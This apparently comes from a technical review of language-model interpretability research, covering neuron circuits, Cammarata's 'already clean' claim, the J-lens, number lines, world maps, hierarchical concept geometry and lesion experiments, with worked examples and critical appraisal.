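Arora and colleagues suggest a deeper reason too. The function σ acts on each activation separately, so training can make one neuron turn on while its neighbours stay off. Nothing like this happens to the separate entries of the output. We could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every weight that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same predictions from completely different entries. There is no reason to expect any single entry to mean something. (The "neurons" in Bolukbasi's study of BERT were entries of this kind, so its bleak results may say little about MLP neurons.)

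The team scored circuits by faithfulness and completeness, the two measures from the section on methods. If *m* is the lead of the right verb over the wrong one, they are

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_{\text{circuit only}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}}-m_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m_{\text{all but circuit}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}}-m_{\text{none}}}.$$

Suppose "are" leads "is" by 5 points in the intact model and by 1 point when every candidate neuron is set to its average activation. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. If everything except the circuit gives a lead of 1.2, the circuit's completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05, where 0 is perfect.

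The circuit of about 200 neurons that scored almost perfectly on both measures contains less than one in 2,000 of the model's 458,752 neurons. Finding a circuit that small also required a better attribution score. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The team eliminated this difference with RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on a given text. The frozen model is linear, so RelP needs only one gradient calculation, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

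The 200 neurons don't do the task on their own, though. The test averaged only MLP neurons and left attention running, so attention could still pass along the information that the subject is plural to the place where the model picks a verb. Choosing between "are" and "is" in sentences built from four templates is also a very easy task.

### From Dallas to Austin

A harder case is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had already studied this question in another model with a kind of transcoder. Arora and colleagues studied it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own neurons instead. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, then selected by hand 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These 23 neurons fell into six groups: Dallas,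 Texas, "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

Researchers who choose neurons by their descriptions can easily find a tidy story, and some of the descriptions fit only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is about words that end in "un". So the team also tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels, while changing the "state" group had no effect. The team chose a factor for each group, and the negative factors have the usual problem of adding a reversed signal.

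The result for one "say a capital" neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, is more convincing. The team multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, which never reverses its signal, on 50 such questions. This was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron does the same job for many states, so it can't be where the model stores the fact about Austin. It seems to help with the last step, giving a capital as the answer.

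### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can be useful units, but they did not ask why so many had looked messy. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. Cammarata had worked on the CLIP study that found the Spider-Man neuron and helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability, so his employer stands to gain if people believe that models are easy to understand.

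His argument starts with Inception v1, the image classifier with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now argues that this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata also rejects the example that introduced superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons, and they thought later neurons could recover the car from them. But superposition requires a later part of the network to recover the feature, as the later layer does in the triangle example. Cammarata says that no later neuron in Inception reads that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit that recovers a feature this way.

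He attributes the shortage of easily interpretable neurons in the network's last layer to its old design. When he retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, the share of such neurons in that layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but they didn't combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

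This challenges the toy models of Elhage's team, in which small networks packed separate features together. Those artificial features had nothing in common, so the networks could not sensibly merge them. A network with too few neurons to represent each kind of car separately can instead represent cars in general. But most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and a language model has to represent things as unrelated as Korean, HTTP requests and Jennifer Aniston.

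For language models, Cammarata relies more on an idea he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would call it polysemantic.

The idea risks being hard to test, because we can link almost any two things by a long enough chain, just as we could rescue the grandmother-cell theory by redefining a cell's concept after each new result. The order in which meanings appear could make it testable. If Cammarata is right, checkpoints saved during training should show each new meaning growing out of an older one, whereas if the packing is arbitrary, unrelated meanings should appear. He reports that the growth pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

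### What counts as one job?

Cammarata estimates, based on preliminary audits of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For comparison, the median neuron in Bricken's one-layer model scored 0 for interpretability.

A pole is half of a neuron. In many newer models, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

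$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here *g* and *u* are the neuron's two templates, and SiLU is a smooth version of the rectifier. The first number acts as a gate that is nearly closed when *g* · *x* is well below zero. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as the second number. The neuron therefore adds its output vector *v* on some texts and −*v* on others, and Cammarata counts these as separate poles.

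Counting the two signs separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects, but it also makes the 90% figure easier to reach. A neuron that is positive for Korean and negative for HTTP requests has two clean poles, although by the older standard it is still polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one main role and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have two such poles.

The number also depends on the cutoff below which we ignore activations. The model's Trump neuron activates strongly for Trump and weakly for related things, such as MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata says he included a score mainly because early readers wanted one, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

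### Removing 92% of the activations

Goodfire followed up in November with a more careful study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The team first tested whether the model needs all its activations. For every token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations are the hardest to interpret, so if the model can mostly do without them, single neurons are a more promising unit to study.

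The team then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's strong activations and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for "Tornado", perhaps because both words end in "-ado".

For the last test, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team checked what could be predicted from it:

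- A judge model with the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model that used the description to guess the activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active, recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it. If an ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible guesses could undo 8 of them, this would mean undoing about 5.8.
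- The description was good enough to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens.

The third result is impressive, because a description that merely fitted the top examples would probably not lead to even better ones. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison, as it was in the search for a politician neuron. Also, if only 1% of passages strongly activate a neuron, a judge that correctly classifies 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest will still be wrong about most of the passages it picks as activating.

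The 73% figure is the better measure of a description because it shows whether the guesses can replace the neuron inside the model. But the guesses leave more than a quarter of the restorable damage unexplained, and the figure covers only strong activations.

### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by focusing on the output vector. An output vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so they needed a way to turn it into words.

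Geva's team had multiplied output vectors directly by the matrix that gives each token its score. This shortcut, known as the logit lens when researchers apply it to the residual stream, ignores everything that later layers do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes the later layers into account. The J-lens works in three steps:

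1. Run the model on many texts and measure how a small change to each entry of the residual stream at layer ℓ would change each entry of the final vector, at the same token or a later one. The table of these rates is a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over texts and positions to get one matrix, *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>.
3. Multiply the vector we want to read by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, then convert the result into token scores as the model normally does.

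In symbols, with *W* as the matrix that produces the scores,

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]\ (t'\ge t),\qquad \text{lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Take a residual stream with just two entries, where the score for "John" depends only on the second. A neuron adds (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "John" nothing. But if a later layer always adds three times the first entry to the second, then

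$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Leaving out the rescaling, the J-lens gives "John" 3 points, which is the neuron's actual effect.

Averaging is also the J-lens's weak point, because the average will hardly show it if later layers use the vector in an unusual way on one kind of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version that works mostly by discarding those gradients. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens may work better in newer models, but its readings need a causal test before we trust them. Shone and Dunlap ran such tests on their hypotheses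 by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes −*v*, and someone who read *v* would get the sign of its contribution wrong. It produces the same output for two unrelated inputs.

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs at different times, or it can add two unrelated concepts at the same time. Researchers had treated these as the same problem. The second is worse, because even with a perfect record of when the neuron fires, we wouldn't know what it contributes to the model. Shone and Dunlap found the second in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

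The 1% figure is only as reliable as the J-lens. Because the lens translates vectors into tokens, it could easily miss a second contribution that no token expresses well, such as "this sentence is a quotation".

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. An old objection to studying neurons was that each layer might use its own code, so that a vector meaning "John" in layer 12 would mean something else in layer 25. We then couldn't tell whether two neurons in different layers do the same job. If meanings are stable, we can compare the neurons' output vectors directly. The code isn't exactly the same in every layer, though, or nobody would need a separate matrix for each one.

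In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. At detecting harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features also did worse than such classifiers. Neurons were better at steering, where they performed about as well as trained methods without needing a trained dictionary. Neurons are also becoming easier to look up. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, added 8.6 million of them from nine models in November 2026, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

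### How many neurons does a token need?

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
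| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The post also reports that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Goodfire didn't remove any of that expert's activations. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If the same removal rule applies to all the neurons, including the shared expert's, the model needs 12%. Both shares are still small, so the correction doesn't refute the claim that activations are sparse.

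The absolute number of neurons is the bigger problem. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and describing each in a 15-word sentence would take over four million words. Arora and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, since even their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router, since a neuron that receives only tokens about computer code will look like a code neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model that Goodfire used.

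### What an average can hide

A 2.9% rise in average loss can be harmless or serious, depending on which tokens it affects. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If the average loss is 2, the rise adds 0.058. If this is spread evenly, the probability of every right token falls by about 6%, which hardly matters. But if the whole rise falls on one token in 100, the loss on each of those tokens goes up by 5.8, and the token's probability drops by a factor of about 330. Those could be the tokens that determine the result of a calculation or whether the model refuses a request.

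The choice of text matters for the same reason. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability largely to explain and predict surprising behaviour, which ordinary documents rarely trigger. A neuron description could score 95% on a normal sample and still fail on jailbreaks. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens known to confuse models, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

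Other critics doubt that readable neurons would explain much about how a model works. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other, because we could know what each neuron means and still not understand how the model works as a whole.

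### Disagreements about facts and about words

Both sides accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues call some of theirs "genuinely polysemantic", while Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, describe polysemanticity as widespread. They disagree less than these descriptions suggest, because Liu and colleagues mean neurons that respond to several distinct concepts. The "John" neuron does this, and it is also one of Shone and Dunlap's best examples of a readable neuron.

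Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as one concept, such as whether "do it yourself" is the same concept as "diy", or whether closely related idioms in two languages are one concept or two. More recordings won't settle this, and Cammarata himself doesn't think much depends on it. The "John" neuron is ambiguous to someone who wants to know what the model's input is about, but not to someone who wants to know why the model wrote "John".

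Other disagreements are about facts. If later layers use combinations of neurons to represent something that no single neuron represents, a list of neurons leaves out part of the model, however good the descriptions are. Cammarata says the standard example of this in Inception was a mistake. That doesn't rule out such combinations in language models. Researchers have found directions that work in these models, such as the one for unknown names in Gemma 2, but haven't reduced them to single neurons. Two other factual questions are whether descriptions stay accurate on unusual text and what share of neurons have one main job. The second is one that inneratom-ai plans to check with a labelling study.

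Even for the cat-and-car neuron, the question of what it detects is partly factual. If it detects a V shape, it should respond to a V on its own and should not respond to a cat or a car with the V covered up.

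## How are related concepts arranged inside a model?

Even a perfect description of every neuron could leave out how concepts relate to each other, for example that Paris is closer to Brussels than to Tokyo. Neuroscientists have studied how the brain represents such relations. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and grid cells fire at regularly spaced points across its surroundings, so together they work like a map. People also seem to arrange numbers along a mental line.

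Language models contain similar arrangements. It's less clear what these arrangements show, because a program that only counts which words appear together can produce many of them too.

### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, is a standard way to study how concepts are arranged. We record an activation vector for each item, calculate the distance between every pair of vectors, and correlate those distances with the ones a hypothesis predicts. RSA can also compare a model with a brain, because it uses only the distances within each and doesn't require their neurons to correspond.

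Suppose we record a model's vectors for 1, 10 and 100 and get the invented distances below. The model might space numbers evenly, or it might space them so that each multiplication by ten covers the same distance.

| Pair | Distance in the model | Evenly spaced | Steps of ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 and 100 | 4 | 90 | 1 |
| 1 and 100 | 8 | 99 | 2 |

The distances between numbers in the model have a correlation of 0.36 with those on an evenly spaced number line and 0.97 with those on a log-compressed one. On a log-compressed line, the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 200, and small numbers are more spread out.

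### Number lines

Young children and people with little formal education tend to place numbers on a line in this compressed way. In *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six language models. Their prompts repeated a few random numbers, as in "7=7", and ended with a new number and an equals sign. The team recorded the vector at the final equals sign for numbers close to powers of ten.

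They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, to reduce each vector to a position on a line. To measure compression, they estimated β, the ratio of each gap between successive powers of ten to the gap before it. If numbers are evenly spaced along the line, β is 10, because the gap from 10 to 100 is ten times the gap from 1 to 10. If the spacing is logarithmic, these gaps are equal and β is 1.

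Five of the six models put the numbers in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, at 0.41. Values of β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, so the lines were roughly logarithmic or more compressed.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also tried a method that uses the numbers' true values to find the best direction, which biases the result towards even spacing. It gave a β of 1.15 to 4.65 in five models and about 15 in Mistral, with a large margin of error. They conclude that only PCA reveals systematic compression. This conclusion seems too strong, because by their own measure a β well below 10 still indicates compression.

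A more serious problem is that larger numbers are longer. A model that represented only a number's length would also space powers of ten evenly. As a control, the team used random strings of letters with matching lengths. In Pythia 2.8B, the letters produced almost the same line as the numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for letters and 0.94 for numbers, and a β of 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers. But the line explained only about half as much of the variation for letters.

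*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) uses RSA to separate the two explanations. The logarithm of a number's size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. Length has some effect, but size seems to matter much more.

Compression may simply be a good way to use limited precision. Wu and colleagues consider an idealised model that can distinguish only so many positions on its line, and is rewarded for telling apart the numbers it sees most. If *p*(*n*) is how often the number *n* appears and φ(*n*) is its position, the best line satisfies

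$$\phi'(n)\propto p(n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(n)\propto\frac1n\;\Rightarrow\;\phi(n)\propto\log n.$$

When a number *n* appears with frequency proportional to 1/*n*, numbers from 10 to 100 appear about as often in total as numbers from 1 to 10, so each range gets an equal share of the line. Real neurons follow this ideal only partly.

### A map of the world in Llama 2

Researchers have mostly used linear probes for places and dates. A linear probe for latitude multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that these sums match the known latitudes in a training set.

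Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and with smaller Pythia models. They ran each name through the model and recorded the residual stream at its last token. The table gives the probes' *R*² on held-out names, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Names | Predicted | Number of names | *R*², 7B | *R*², 70B |
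|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Latitude and longitude | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | Latitude and longitude | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

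Nonlinear probes, though more flexible, did hardly any better than linear ones. The probes improved steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues later recovered a world map from all 17 models they tested.

However, a probe can produce a map even if the model doesn't have one. Suppose the model has only two directions, one for "in France" and one for "in Japan". A probe could give these directions weights of 46 and 36, roughly the two countries' latitudes, and predict the latitudes of French and Japanese cities well. The geography would then come from the probe's training data.

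To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on places from all but one country and tested them on the missing one. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction on the map but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that this is only weak evidence for a real map, because the model could have directions for regions that cross borders, such as Western Europe.

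The error rose less for dates than for locations. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to what guessing would give.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual space and time neurons by looking for neurons whose input or output vectors were similar to the probe's direction. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, which is far too high to be luck across more than 31,000 works. Unlike an entity cell, this neuron varies with when a work came out and doesn't pick out any particular work.

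### Animal, mammal, dog

Other concepts form a hierarchy. A dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose that each step down adds a new direction perpendicular to the concept above. In three dimensions, this could look like

$$\text{animal}=(1,0,0),\quad \text{mammal}=(1,1,0),\quad \text{dog}=(1,1,1),\quad \text{bird}=(1,-1,0).$$

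The difference between mammal and animal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. If we steer the model from mammal to bird, only the second number changes, so the model should still treat the thing as an animal. Categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish should form the corners of a simplex, which for four categories is a tetrahedron.

The team tested this in Google's Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts words into broader and narrower categories, and found the predicted right angles. A later version by Park and colleagues added Llama 3. The tests used the vectors with which the model scores possible next tokens. As *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, this limits the method to single-token concepts, so it can't test whether the model represents Babe Ruth as a kind of baseball player.

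The right angles may not mean much, though. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with categories of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". These categories also form simplices and right angles. According to the post, this happens because random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular.

That explanation is incomplete, because if a concept and its supposed parent are unrelated vectors of equal length, the difference between them is not perpendicular to the parent. The cosine of the angle is about −0.71 instead of 0. But the method estimates each concept from the words below it, so many of the same words count towards both "mammal" and "animal". If the mammal words average (2, 0) and the bird words average (0, 2), the average for all animals is (1, 1). Mammal minus animal is then (1,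 −1), which is exactly perpendicular to (1, 1), and the same would be true if the two groups were lists of nonsense words.

The post also finds that the directions for joy and sadness are perpendicular and argues that they should be opposite. This argument is less convincing, because joy and sadness are both emotions and people write about them in similar contexts.

### Do features form lobes?

Researchers who plotted SAE features had already noticed that related features sit near each other. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for larger groups among about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They call these groups lobes, after the regions of the brain.

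Researchers first grouped the model's features without using their directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, recorded which features were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens, and grouped features that tended to occur together. With two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

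The team then checked whether features in the same group also had similar directions, using two tests:

- They grouped the features again by direction alone and measured how well the two groupings matched. The match was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled labels.
- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On held-out features, it beat the same test on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

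These numbers show that the match isn't due to chance, but not that it is close. With 16,000 features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. Some relationship is also expected, because two features with similar templates will often be active on the same text.

The comparison with the brain is loose, and Li and colleagues call it playful. Brain cells in the same lobe are physically close together, while features in the same lobe of a model only have similar directions. The team also didn't test what the model loses when a lobe is damaged.

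On a smaller scale, researchers looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". At first they found mostly noise, partly because a major direction in the early layers represented word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria". After they removed such distractions, the steps from countries to their capitals lined up much better. However, their removal method uses the labels to separate the groups, so some improvement was inevitable.

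### One feature for several languages

If a model arranges concepts by meaning, it should represent the same concept similarly in different languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude and the Paris neuron in Qwen are two examples of this. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that the models used highly similar features across languages.

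Similar features could still have different effects in each language, so an intervention is more informative. *On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages* describes one in Gemma 2B. The model chooses between a singular and a plural verb using a direction that represents whether the subject is singular or plural. An attention head writes this direction, and a small set of neurons in the last layers reads it. The direction is the same in English and Spanish, and changing it flipped the model's predictions in Spanish. This is good evidence that the model uses one shared signal, at least for a simple rule in two fairly similar languages.

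A model can use the same units for several languages and still perform worse in some of them. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that combine several facts. In languages with less training data, models failed because attention heads shared by all the languages didn't pass information on to the right knowledge neurons. Retraining only those heads improved the answers significantly.

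### Geometry from counting words

None of these arrangements necessarily requires a sophisticated model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from how often words appear near each other. The embeddings approximately match a table of association scores:

$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

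Here *Pᵢⱼ* is how often words *i* and *j* appear together, and *PᵢPⱼ* is how often they would do so by chance.

To see how this produces a circle, suppose each season has a score of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite season. We need four vectors whose dot products equal these scores, and the following ones work:

$$\text{spring}=(1,1,0),\quad\text{summer}=(1,0,1),\quad\text{autumn}=(1,-1,0),\quad\text{winter}=(1,0,-1).$$

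The first number is the same for every season. The other two place the seasons evenly around a circle, although the table contained only association scores.

Karkada and colleagues proved that if the association between two words depends only on how far apart the things they name are in time or space, the vectors for months form a circle, those for years an open curve and those for places a curved map. These predictions matched both word embeddings and the internal vectors of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales.

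The months still formed a circle after the team removed all counts of two months appearing together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, so the months' associations with thousands of other words were enough to recover their order.

Hierarchies can arise in the same way. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words appear together less often the further apart they are in WordNet. They proved that embeddings based on this pattern first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. The vectors in Gemma 2B had a similar structure. A model based only on these word statistics also reproduced the near-right angles that Park's team had found. The angles did not appear when concepts were paired with the wrong parents.

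Writers mention Paris and Brussels together partly because the cities are close, so the statistics of text contain real geography, and a model's map of the world reflects it. But such a map is poor evidence that the model reasons about space, because word embeddings also contain one and can't reason.

Language models add information from context to these statistics. For example, "May" is both a month and a common verb, and when the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the months form a more accurate circle in later layers.

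### Does the model use the map?

A model could answer "What month is five months after November?" by moving five-twelfths of the way around the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which models use such geometry, for example to decide where to insert line breaks. But a model that has such a circle may not calculate by moving around it. One study they cite, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues in 2026, reports that Llama handles cyclic concepts with base-10 addition.

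*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* distinguishes between testing whether a model can be steered towards a different parent concept and the stronger test of whether the change fits the rest of the hierarchy. For example, if we make a model treat a whale as a fish, the model should stop treating the whale as a mammal but still treat it as an animal.

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on their time neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B. They gave the model the name of a famous song, film or book and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. Setting the neuron to different values changed the predicted decade for all three works. They also tried nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. The neuron can therefore influence the dates the model predicts, but three works are a small sample.

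To test whether the model normally relies on such neurons, Gurnee and Tegmark set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time. For each, they listed the ten places in a set of Wikipedia articles where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, most of these were codes for types of climate, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. In the worst case, the right token became about eight times less likely (the loss rose by 2.1). For the other space neuron, the word that became harder to predict was usually "Europe", as in "one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe". For both time neurons, the affected places were mostly titles of songs and albums.

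These results fit a model that uses rough information about place and period to narrow down the next word. They don't require a map with coordinates, since a neuron for tropical climates or European places would have much the same effect. The lists also include only the worst cases, so the neurons may hardly matter for most text about places and dates.

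## Does damage to selected units cause selective deficits, as in brain injury?

Most of the ablations so far have targeted one neuron, one fact or one concept. Researchers have also removed groups of units chosen for a broad function, such as language, to see whether a model loses that ability and keeps the others. Some of these experiments produce fairly selective losses, with the clearest separation between grammar and reasoning. The evidence that language is separate from factual knowledge is much weaker.

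### What neurologists learn from injury

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, such as a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, halting fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Since the 1860s, neurologists have used such cases to work out what different parts of the brain do.

Suppose damage to area A ruins a patient's grammar but leaves arithmetic intact. Area A might be specialised for grammar, or grammar might just be more fragile, so that damage anywhere would affect it first. To tell these apart, neurologists look for another patient with the opposite pattern. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation, as in this example with invented scores out of 100:

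| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 95 | 95 |
| Damage to area A | 40 | 93 |
| Damage to area B | 94 | 45 |

If grammar were simply more fragile, damage to area B would have hurt grammar more than arithmetic.

According to *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), people with damage confined to the brain's language areas have severe language problems but can largely still do arithmetic, reason and understand what other people believe.

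Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, trace the idea of damaging artificial networks back to Hinton and Shallice, who in 1991 damaged a small network and got errors like those of people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. Two years later, Plaut and Shallice showed that even a network without separate modules can produce a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs one task more and damage in another place impairs a second task more. This can happen when both tasks use areas A and B but depend on them to different degrees. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two tasks rely on different parts to different extents, but it doesn't prove that each task has a part to itself.

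### Finding a language network with 480 strings

Neuroscientists often find a person's language areas with a functional localizer. They record the brain while the person reads sentences and then lists of made-up words, and pick the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same test to language models:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each, and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
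2. Record every unit at the output of each layer.
3. Use a *t*-test to rank the units by how much more active they are on sentences.
4. Call the top 1%, or a smaller share, the model's language network.

The units here are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,311.

The team set the selected units to zero in ten models and tested them on three collections of language tasks. Removing 0.125% of the units caused a clear drop in performance (an effect size of 0.8, conventionally large), while removing as many random units had little effect (0.1). When the team removed the top 1% from Mistral 7B, the model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with a random 1% removed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

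This is strong evidence that the selected units matter, but weaker evidence that they are specialised for language. The comparison used equal numbers of selected and random units, but the selected units may have been more active, so some of the extra damage could come from setting larger values to zero. Zeroing an entry of the residual stream can also remove much more than one neuron's contribution.

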